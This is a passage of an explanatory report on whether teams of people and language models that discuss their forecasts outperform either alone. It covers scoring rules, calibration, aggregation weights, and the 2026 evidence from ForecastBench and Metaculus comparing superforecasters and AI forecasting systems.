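# Do Teams of People and Language Models That Discuss Their Forecasts Predict Better Than Either Alone?

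## What the question compares and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing evidence when no formula settles the answer. For most of its history, people did this alone, in teams or in large crowds. Language models, AI systems trained to predict and produce text, can now take a question and some news and output a probability with reasons for it. This makes it possible to form hybrid teams, whose final forecasts draw on both people and language models. Team members can also deliberate, which means they exchange estimates or reasons and can then revise their forecasts. Whether deliberation makes the team more accurate than the people or the models alone depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy, and much more on what they compare the team with.

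To be scored, a forecasting question needs a rule that decides the answer and a date by which the answer will be known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also requires forecasters to use only information available before the forecast, so a model whose training text already contains the outcome is not forecasting.

One such question is whether China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would exceed 18.0 percent. Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, answer 5, 10 and 30 percent, and a language model answers 60 percent. These four numbers are illustrative, but the question is real, and forecasts on the platform Metaculus showed a similar gap. Professional forecasters put the chance at 6 percent, and AI forecasting systems ("bots") put it at 62 percent. The rate did exceed 18.0 percent. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting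 accuracy of AI*, the professionals relied on the usual seasonal decline, while the bots' forecasts carried forward a sharp rise in July. The page presents the question as one of the bots' biggest wins, so the example makes the model look unusually good. It is useful here because the two sides disagreed for reasons they could have told each other.

### Scoring a single forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ana's score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the model's is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

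The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern score for a yes-or-no question. Some older papers use that scale.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Ana gave it 0.05, so her log loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. The model's is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. Lower is again better, though some platforms drop the minus sign and report a log score in which higher is better.

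| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Ben | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Carla | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Language model | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Both rules are proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a proper rule as one under which a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating an honest belief. For the Brier score, suppose Carla believes the chance is q and states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q.

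The unsquared gap lacks this property, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. If Carla believes the probability is 30 percent and states p, her expected unsquared gap is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest when she states zero.

The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99 to 99.9 percent. If the event happens, the forecaster's log loss falls by about 0.009. If it does not, the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

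The choice between the Brier score and log loss can reverse a ranking. If nine of ten events happen, someone who said 99 percent each time has a better average Brier score than someone who said 70 percent each time (0.098 against 0.130), but a worse average log loss (0.470 against 0.441). Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many questions. A claim that hybrid teams "predict better" is therefore stronger when it holds under both scores.

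### Calibration, which needs many questions

A forecaster's score on one question is very weak evidence of skill. If the unemployment rate had stayed at or below 18.0, Ana would have scored 0.0025 and the model 0.36, even though no one's reasoning would have been different.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, measured over many questions. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, 9 of the 12 events given a 75 percent chance happened, which is perfect calibration at that probability. But 2 of the 8 events given 0 percent happened, and only 7 of the 8 given 100 percent did, so the forecaster was overconfident at both extremes.

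The average Brier score in that case is 0.199, and it splits into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, here 0.012, is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution, here 0.061, is the credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty, here 0.249, depends only on how often the events happened overall and is the same for every forecaster who faces those questions. (On log loss the same forecaster fares infinitely badly, because two events with a stated probability of zero took place. Metaculus avoids this by limiting answers to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.)

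Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. In Brier's 1950 example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale, while the actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. Discussion in hybrid teams could improve calibration while harming the ability to tell cases apart, or the reverse. For example, a group whose forecasts become less extreme through discussion may become less overconfident but also lose its ability to tell cases apart.

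### Turning several forecasts into one

A team needs a single forecast, usually the mean or median of its members' forecasts. The mean of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's forecasts is 15 percent and their median is 10 percent. With the model as a fourth member, the mean is 26.25 percent and the median, halfway between the two middle values, is 20 percent. The Brier score is 0.54 for the four-member mean and 0.64 for the median.

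The median resists outliers. If the model had answered 99 percent instead of 60, the mean would have risen to 36 percent and the median would have stayed at 20. Using the median therefore protects the team's forecast from one member's wild error, but it can also leave out what only one member knows. Metaculus takes the median when it forms teams for yes-or-no questions.

Either rule also determines how much the model counts. In a four-member mean, its weight is a quarter. Someone who thinks of the team as two sides, people and machine, might first average the people's forecasts (15 percent) and then average the result with the model's forecast, which gives 37.5 percent and a Brier score of 0.39. Even before any discussion, the team's score ranges from 0.39 to 0.64 depending on how the forecasts are combined.

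### How far a person moves toward a model

When a person sees a model's forecast and then revises, the revision has a simple description:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

Here x is the person's first estimate, m the model's, and y the final forecast. The weight on advice, 1 − α, is the share of the distance from x to m that the person moves. This form of the formula comes from *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), a study of an eight-month geopolitical tournament in which some forecasters could see the output of statistical models. The average α was 0.86. If Ben's α is the same, his forecast moves from 10 percent to 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 60 = 17 percent.

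A more recent forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), reports a weight on advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. With a weight of 0.41, Ben's final forecast would be 30.5 percent. The statistical models of 2020 differ from a current AI adviser, so the difference between the 2020 figure and 0.41 does not measure a trend.

The weight can be calculated from data as (y − x)/(m − x). This ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate and the advice nearly coincide, so *Strategic Advice* excludes gaps of less than five units and trims the ratios to lie between 0 and 1. Abeliuk and colleagues never saw anyone's first estimate, so they inferred it from a control group that had no access to the models. They acknowledge that an α near 1 can mean distrust of the machine or strong confidence in one's own view.

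If Ana, Ben and Carla all consult the same model with α = 0.86, the formula moves their forecasts closer to one another as well as to the model's. The gap between Ana's and Carla's forecasts shrinks from 25 points to 21.5.

### Four comparisons

All four then exchange reasons. Ben explains the seasonal decline, and the model's text describes the July rise. Ana revises to 20 percent, Ben to 30, and Carla to 45, while the model's forecast falls to 50. The mean is now 36.25 percent, and whether its Brier score of 0.41 is a good result depends on the baseline it is compared with.

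| Baseline | Forecast | Brier score | The discussing team (0.41) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (mean) | 15% | 0.72 | better by 0.32 |
| Model alone | 60% | 0.16 | worse by 0.25 |
| The better of the two | 60% | 0.16 | worse by 0.25 |
| No-discussion average of all four | 26.25% | 0.54 | better by 0.14 |

When the model is strong, the easiest test for a combined forecast is whether it beats the people alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call success on this test "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the people and the model. This report calls the second result "complementarity", but other papers use that word differently. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, apply it to an improvement over the human alone, and *Epistemology gives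 a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) requires active exchange between the two sides, which would rule out simply averaging their forecasts.

In the largest body of evidence, whether the result is positive or negative depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the combination beats both. The experiments cover many kinds of task but include few forecasts and few discussing groups, so they are more useful here as a warning about baselines than as evidence on hybrid teams.

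How much the first and third comparisons differ depends on how far apart people and models are in accuracy. In forecasting they are now close. Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between a team of professionals and a team of bots in its spring 2026 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people selected for their top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

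On a single yes-or-no question, an average of the human and model forecasts can never achieve complementarity, because it lies between the two and one of them is closer to the truth. An average can achieve it only across many questions, when people are closer on some and the model on others. The better of the two is also identified only after the forecasts are scored, so a team choosing whom to trust in advance could not have relied on knowing it. Researchers also identify the better of the two at different levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), for instance, subtracts the higher of the human's and the AI's accuracy separately for each participant.

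Unlike these baselines, the no-discussion average isolates the effect of discussion. It holds the members, their initial information and the method of averaging fixed, and changes only whether the members exchanged views and revised their forecasts. In the example, the discussing team beats the people alone by 0.32. Adding the model to the average without discussion accounts for 0.18 of that, and discussion accounts for the remaining 0.14.

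A team can gain from discussion and still fail at complementarity, as the example team did. The reverse can also happen. If over a hundred questions the people score 0.18, the model 0.17, their plain average 0.15 and the discussing team 0.155, the team has beaten both the people and the model but done worse than the plain average of their forecasts without discussion.

The averaging rule has to be the same before and after discussion. With the two-sided rule, which gives the model half the weight, the forecast in the example goes from 37.5 percent before discussion to about 41 percent after, and the gain from discussion falls from 0.14 to 0.04. Much of what discussion achieved under the four-member mean was to pull the people toward the model, and giving the model more weight would have moved the average the same way without discussion. The forecasts also need to carry the same date, or the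 effect of news that arrives between rounds will look like a gain from discussion. A second attempt may help even without discussion, so the strictest design includes a group that revises without seeing anyone else's view.

### Four arrangements

Studies that people cite on this subject differ in who sees whose forecast, and who may then change their own.

In averaging, people and models forecast separately and a formula combines the results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a test on business ventures, took this approach and found no gain from combining its best human with its best model. It names live collaboration as a different arrangement that it did not test. The possible gain from averaging depends on error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters err on the same questions in the same direction. Byun and Wilder find that this correlation is positive between people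 and language models.

When one person consults a model, the person may revise their forecast, but the model's stays fixed, as in the tournament that Abeliuk and colleagues analysed. The weight on advice fully describes the numerical influence in this arrangement, but not whether the person revised their forecasts on the right questions.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested discussion among language models, with no people involved. Groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, then each model received the others' forecasts and reasoning and made a second forecast. The study compared each group's median forecast before and after this exchange, which is the proper way to compare discussion with no discussion. When the three models were different and had the same information, log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model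 did not improve in the second round, which suggests that a second attempt alone did not cause the improvement.

In a mixed group that discusses, people and models see one another's estimates and reasons, then revise their own forecasts. Ben can correct the model about seasonal patterns, and the model's reply can change Carla's mind about Ben. Every member's second forecast may depend on every other member's first, so a single weight on advice can't describe the revisions. Researchers need a weight for each person and each model, and a record of any argument that moved someone's forecast beyond all the estimates shared.

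## How accurate people and language models are when each forecasts alone

As recently as 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI forecasting systems. At the end of 2026, the available tests no longer show a reliable difference between them. The main evidence comes from two comparisons on live questions, whose answers nobody knew at the time. Both comparisons tested people and AI systems separately, so they show the accuracy that a hybrid team has to beat.

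Earlier claims that AI had caught up mostly rested on backtests, in which a model answers questions that have already resolved. Metaculus' synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 on old questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers reported that 1.65 percent of its search results leaked later information, which could explain the 0.003 lead.

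### ForecastBench and the July 2026 finding

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Software generates the "dataset questions" from templates and public data series, such as economic statistics and share prices. The "market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Dataset questions suit language models because much of the work is looking up data and finding how often something has happened before. Market questions more often call for judgment about a one-off event.

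The human standard is the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters. The tournament leaderboard accepts systems that use search, extra training and several models at once, so a "model alone" can be a small team of models. The leading system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

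*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's straight-line extrapolation at the time had models matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July the institute announced that models had probably matched them.

The announcement rests on tests of whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's value means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large 41 percent of the time. The test did not detect a difference, but that does not show that the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters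 were still in the top row of the table the institute posted with the announcement, and the lower p-values for the other three submissions give somewhat more reason to suspect a real human lead than Cassi's does.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecaster median. However, models can see the market price on these questions, and *The copier line* (2026) reports that none of 527 ForecastBench forecasters demonstrably beat the price they were shown.

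The human forecasts date from 2024, and today's systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered. The institute therefore has to adjust for difficulty and extrapolate, and it warns that this becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts and their underlying adjusted score had not changed. A shift in the reference point that sets the scale caused the fall, so the index is a poor guide to trends.

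The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December. The blogger Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, still cited the July post on November 19 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

### FutureEval and its live professionals

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by recruiting people again each season. *FutureEval* (2026) describes its program, which combines a leaderboard of models, tournaments for bots and a human baseline from the platform's "Pro Forecasters". Metaculus picks them for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

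In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that did best on other questions, which the professionals had not been asked. This matters because choosing the winners on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. It then combined each side's forecasts and compared the two teams with a head-to-head score:

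Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The score for each question is the professionals' log loss minus the bots' log loss, multiplied by 100. This equals 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. A positive score favors the bots, and zero is a tie. For example, the bots gave a 62 percent chance that Chinese youth unemployment would be above 18.0 percent, and the professionals gave 6 percent. The rate was above 18.0 percent, so the score is 100 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.06), or about +234. Had it stayed at or below 18.0 percent, the score would have been about −91.

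| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.935 |

(The spring p-value is twice the one-sided value that Metaculus published, and the summer interval is worked out from the p-value.)

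For yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent of the probability that the professionals gave it. An average of −0.26 means they gave it about 99.7 percent. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784), so the series is evidence of a large improvement after mid-2025 but not of smaller changes. A single surprise as large as the one on the unemployment question would move a 99-question average by more than two points, which is more than the whole gap between bots and professionals in either 2026 season.

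The near-tie also depends on which bots are on the team. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, probably because the team included weaker bots. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten did somewhat better, but scores fell as larger teams added weaker bots.

Individual results still favor people. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Rankings of individuals are noisier than team comparisons, because more contestants means more chances for someone to be lucky. In the spring, the professionals led clearly as individuals but barely led as a team, possibly because they could see one another's forecasts. Each person's forecast would then already contain some of what the group knew, so taking the median would add less.

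### The first Metaculus Cup won by an AI

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that people and bots enter together. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won it for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). This was almost certainly the summer Cup, since the fall Cup is scheduled to run until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). On August 20, the bot laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

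A win like this is weaker evidence than the FutureEval series because hundreds of people enter, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. De Neufville also compares the Cup results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

The Cup better shows the gap between specialized systems and ordinary models. In the spring 2026 Cup, a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third, while a bot that Metaculus built by giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet news and a standard prompt came 33rd. The bot still finished ahead of the great majority of the 1,130 human entrants, but it was in the lower half of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions. Alexander estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized systems. A person who asks a chatbot for a probability may therefore not be using the kind of system that tied with the professionals.

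### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench finding in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the human baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives. The company points to the Good Judgment Project, whose randomized experiments found that teams outperform individuals. If that advantage carries over, the models have caught up with the average of a panel whose members hardly talked to each other, and superforecasters at their best would still be ahead.

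The description of the 2024 exercise comes from Good Judgment itself. The institute concedes that the baseline is old but does not list the lack of discussion among its caveats. Its planned new round would update the baseline, but it would address the lack of discussion only if the superforecasters can work as a team.

FutureEval gives a partial test of the objection, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season. Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the professionals had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could talk in the comments. Metaculus then took the median of their forecasts. The bot team still came within 1.25 points of the professionals in the spring and 0.26 in the summer.

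That result is substantial evidence against the claim that a new human team able to discuss its forecasts would regain a clear lead. It does not show how discussion affected accuracy, because no comparison group of professionals forecast alone and it is unclear how much the ten talked. Three days is also too short to test the effect of revising forecasts over months, which is one of the two things Good Judgment says the 2024 baseline leaves out.

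*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including the Pros, use language models. If some Pros did so for these questions, FutureEval's "people alone" results partly reflect people working with AI, and people without AI might have done worse.

To support its case, Good Judgment also quotes a statement from Metaculus that the professionals had led "by a large margin". That was true of the four seasons up to mid-2025, but results from the two seasons since then do not support it.

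Its complaint about the questions is more convincing. One of the "market questions" it criticizes asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the new and poorly documented situations its clients ask about. It offers the US Federal Reserve's decision of September 2025 as a counterexample. Superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the Financial Times tested dipped below 90. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast of 100 percent is little evidence of skill, and a wrong one would have meant an infinite log loss.

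Other evidence suggests that parity does not extend to every kind of question. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these. People and AI have both forecast AI progress badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander lists among their underestimates.

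Many of the people making claims in this dispute have something to sell. Good Judgment says that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. De Neufville, who thinks AI is now close to the top humans, works with Preseen. Metaculus sells the services of its Pro Forecasters and also hosts the bots that compete with them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder describes turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market with an AI, but founders who lost money have less reason to mention it. The FutureEval scores deserve more weight than these claims because the people and language models both had to commit to their forecasts before the answers were known.

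### When the model is no longer the weaker member

Forecasting better than the people alone has become an easy standard for a hybrid team to meet, especially when the people are not professionals. By October 2025, the median member of the public had fallen from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year. A team of such people could now improve a great deal by using a good AI system's forecast in place of its own.

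With top forecasters the two sides are about equal, and this makes complementarity easier to reach. When a team takes the mean of a human forecast and a model forecast, the Brier score of the result is:

Score of the mean = average of the two scores − (gap between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

The second term is what the team gains from disagreement. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, for an average of 0.091. The mean of their forecasts would have beaten the superforecasters only if the two forecasts typically differed by more than 20 percentage points. If the two sides have equal scores, any disagreement makes the mean beat both over a set of questions. Professionals and bots still disagreed in the spring season, when the professionals were closer to the truth on 64 percent of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

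When a model is as accurate as a person, the person should give its forecast a weight of one half, which is the best fixed weight under the Brier score. A smaller weight made sense when models were usually less accurate than people. In the 2020 tournament, forecasters moved only 14 percent of the way toward statistical models' forecasts. A professional who now moves that little toward an equally accurate model loses about half of the possible improvement in score.

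Averaging forecasts made without discussion already gains accuracy from disagreement, so discussion has a harder standard to meet. If talking brings everyone to the same number, averaging can no longer improve accuracy, and discussion helps only if that number is more accurate than the average of the original forecasts.

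## Averaging human and model forecasts without any discussion

Averaging always improves accuracy when people and a model are equally accurate and disagree, but usually one side is less accurate. Including that side can still help, depending on how much less accurate it is and how often both sides make the same mistakes. Every study in this section combined the forecasts by formula, without discussion, so the results don't show how well teams predict when they discuss their forecasts.

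### When the worse forecaster helps

For two forecasters who answer the same questions, a is the better one's typical error and b is the worse one's. Typical error is the square root of the Brier score, so a Brier score of 0.09 means a typical error of 0.30. The forecasters' error correlation, ρ, is the average product of their errors divided by ab. It is 1 when one forecaster's errors are always the same positive multiple of the other's, and 0 when errors in the same direction and errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average.

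The error of an equal average is half the sum of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over the questions gives:

Score of the equal average = (a² + b² + 2ρab) ÷ 4

The better forecaster alone scores a², so the equal average is an improvement only if:

b² + 2ρab < 3a²

If the worse forecaster's typical error is 1.5 times the better one's, then b = 1.5a. Dividing the condition by a² gives 2.25 + 3ρ < 3, so the correlation ρ must be below 0.25.

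A team can also give the worse forecaster a smaller weight, w:

Score = (1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

At w = 0, the score is a², the same as the better forecaster's alone. Raising w slightly above zero changes the score at a rate of 2ρab − 2a², so the score improves whenever ρ < a/b. With b = 1.5a, the limit on ρ rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. The weight that minimizes the score is (a² − ρab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab).

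The table uses a = 0.30 and b = 0.45, so the better forecaster scores 0.090 alone and the worse one 0.203.

| Error correlation | Equal average | Best weight on the worse forecaster | Score with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 31% | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 26% | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 14% | 0.087 |
| 0.67 | 0.118 | 0% | 0.090 |

At a correlation of 0.5, an equally weighted average is much worse than the better forecast alone, and the best weighting improves on that forecast by only 0.003. Above 0.67, the best weight on the worse forecast is negative, so the team should shift the better forecast away from the worse one. Few teams would do this by hand, but fitted formulas sometimes do.

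These thresholds hold for the Brier score, not for log loss. They also assume that one weight applies to every question, and that a, b and ρ will be the same on future questions as on past ones.

On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors tend to be highly correlated, even between people who have never met. If Ana says 5 percent, Ben says 10 percent and the event happens, both forecasts are far too low. Reading the same news raises the correlation further. So can consulting the same AI, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes as a new form of social influence on forecasters. A model's forecast may also repeat human ones, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts can leak into a model's training data or search results. In that case, averaging partly counts the same opinion twice.

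### Adding a model to a human forecast

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, combined their system's forecasts with prediction market prices, which serve as the crowd's probabilities. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025, and posed each as a question at five dates. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. The weights that best fitted the outcomes were one third for the system and two thirds for the market, and this mixture scored 0.106, better than either alone.

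By the formulas above, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.81. Averaging could still help because one typical error was only 1.07 times the other. At 1.5 times, the same correlation would have ruled out any gain. An equal average would have scored about 0.107 and captured roughly three quarters of the gain without any fitting.

On a smaller set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, mixing did not help. The system scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079. The system had probably already used the market price. In a separate comparison on these questions, Alur and colleagues found that it scored 0.075 with the market price in its prompt and 0.085 without it.

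A larger test also suggests that a model adds more if it forecasts before seeing the human forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) gave four openly available models 4,974 resolved questions and no search tool. They then combined the models' answers with an existing forecast, which came from a market or a crowd on most questions and from statistical models on 520. The best language model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than the existing forecast's (0.0946 against 0.0757), but the combination scored 0.0732, which was 3.35 percent better than the existing forecast (95 percent interval 1.8 to 4.9). When the models saw the existing forecast first, the possible gain from combining fell by about half.

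The models also helped less on questions where more people had taken part. Their total weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large real-money market, the gain was about 0.0004 and not distinguishable from zero. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had held back, the gain was 0.0023, but the interval included zero.

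Both studies concern real events, but the models answered most or all of the questions after the outcomes were known. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* avoided that problem by having experienced managers, trained investors and a range of models compare 30 Kickstarter projects that were still raising money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts finally raised, compared with 0.45 for the best human ranking. Teams that combined people with models did no better than the best model alone. Thirty projects are a small sample, but the gap between people and models was far wider than the market's lead over the AIA Forecaster.

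### Accuracy against diversity

A team that can afford only a few forecasts may have to choose between a more accurate member and one that makes different mistakes. For any number of members with equal weights:

Score of the average = average score of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic examined this choice for crowds made up only of models. They ran five models on 113 Metaculus questions about real events that had resolved between May and July 2025, and tried all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

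Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but it was the hardest member to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a constant 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The exact figures partly reflect luck, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals.

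More spread does not always help, since a wild forecaster raises the average error along with the spread. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore measured how far the models' errors were correlated. He put 254 resolved questions from the play-money market Manifold to 15 models without search, and tested ways of combining them on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The plain mean scored 0.313. A logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions, scored 0.241. (The twelve-model "silicon crowd" study had simply taken the median, which did worse than the mean here.)

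The regression gave larger weights to models with more independent errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) but not to more accurate ones (−0.08). With only fifteen models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative.

A bigger reason for caution is that always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the plain mean and barely worse than the learned mixture. Some of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme, which could also have helped a single overconfident model.

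### Why the best weights are hard to know in advance

Good weights can make an averaged forecast much better. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs of models from ForecastBench, leaving out the strongest model in each comparison group. With learned weights, 95.7 percent of the pairs did at least as well as their better member, compared with 65.7 percent with a simple mean.

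Peng and colleagues learned the weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half, so the weights came from the same period as the questions they were tested on. A real team has to learn its weights from past questions and use them on future ones. Peng and colleagues also did not require the weights to add up to one, which lets the formula correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall, as well as setting how much each member counts.

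Weights based on past results can become outdated because models change quickly. Weights fitted to Metaculus's spring 2025 tournament, when the professionals were still clearly ahead, would have given the bots too little influence a year later.

A model can also look more accurate than it is on old questions, because its training text may contain the answers. In Douven's full set of questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 35.8 percent worse than that of the large commercial models. On the 94 questions without this contamination, the difference was only 8.9 percent. A team that fitted its weights on the contaminated questions would have given the large models weight partly because their training text contained the answers.

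Even with clean data, estimating weights from few questions adds error, as the AIA Forecaster's result on 76 questions shows. On the questions used for fitting, the best mixture can't score worse than the system alone, because it could give the system all the weight. The score therefore worsened from 0.075 to 0.079 on questions left out of the fitting because the weights were estimated from so small a sample. When a team has a short record and its two sides are about equally accurate, equal weights are usually safer.

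### Weighting each judgment by its confidence

A fixed weight gives a person the same influence on every question, even if they are sure about one and guessing on the next. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) varies each member's influence with their confidence. In its main test, the task was to tell a published neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results, not to predict future events. The study used 503 judgments from 171 neuroscience experts, and three Llama 2 models.

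Each member first chooses a version and gives a confidence. The experts used a slider. For a model, the measure was how much more predictable it found the wording of one version than of the other. The confidence then gets a plus sign if the member chose version A and a minus sign if the member chose version B. Finally, a logistic regression on cases with known answers learns a weight for each member, and these weights turn the signed confidences into a probability:

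Probability that A is real = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M))

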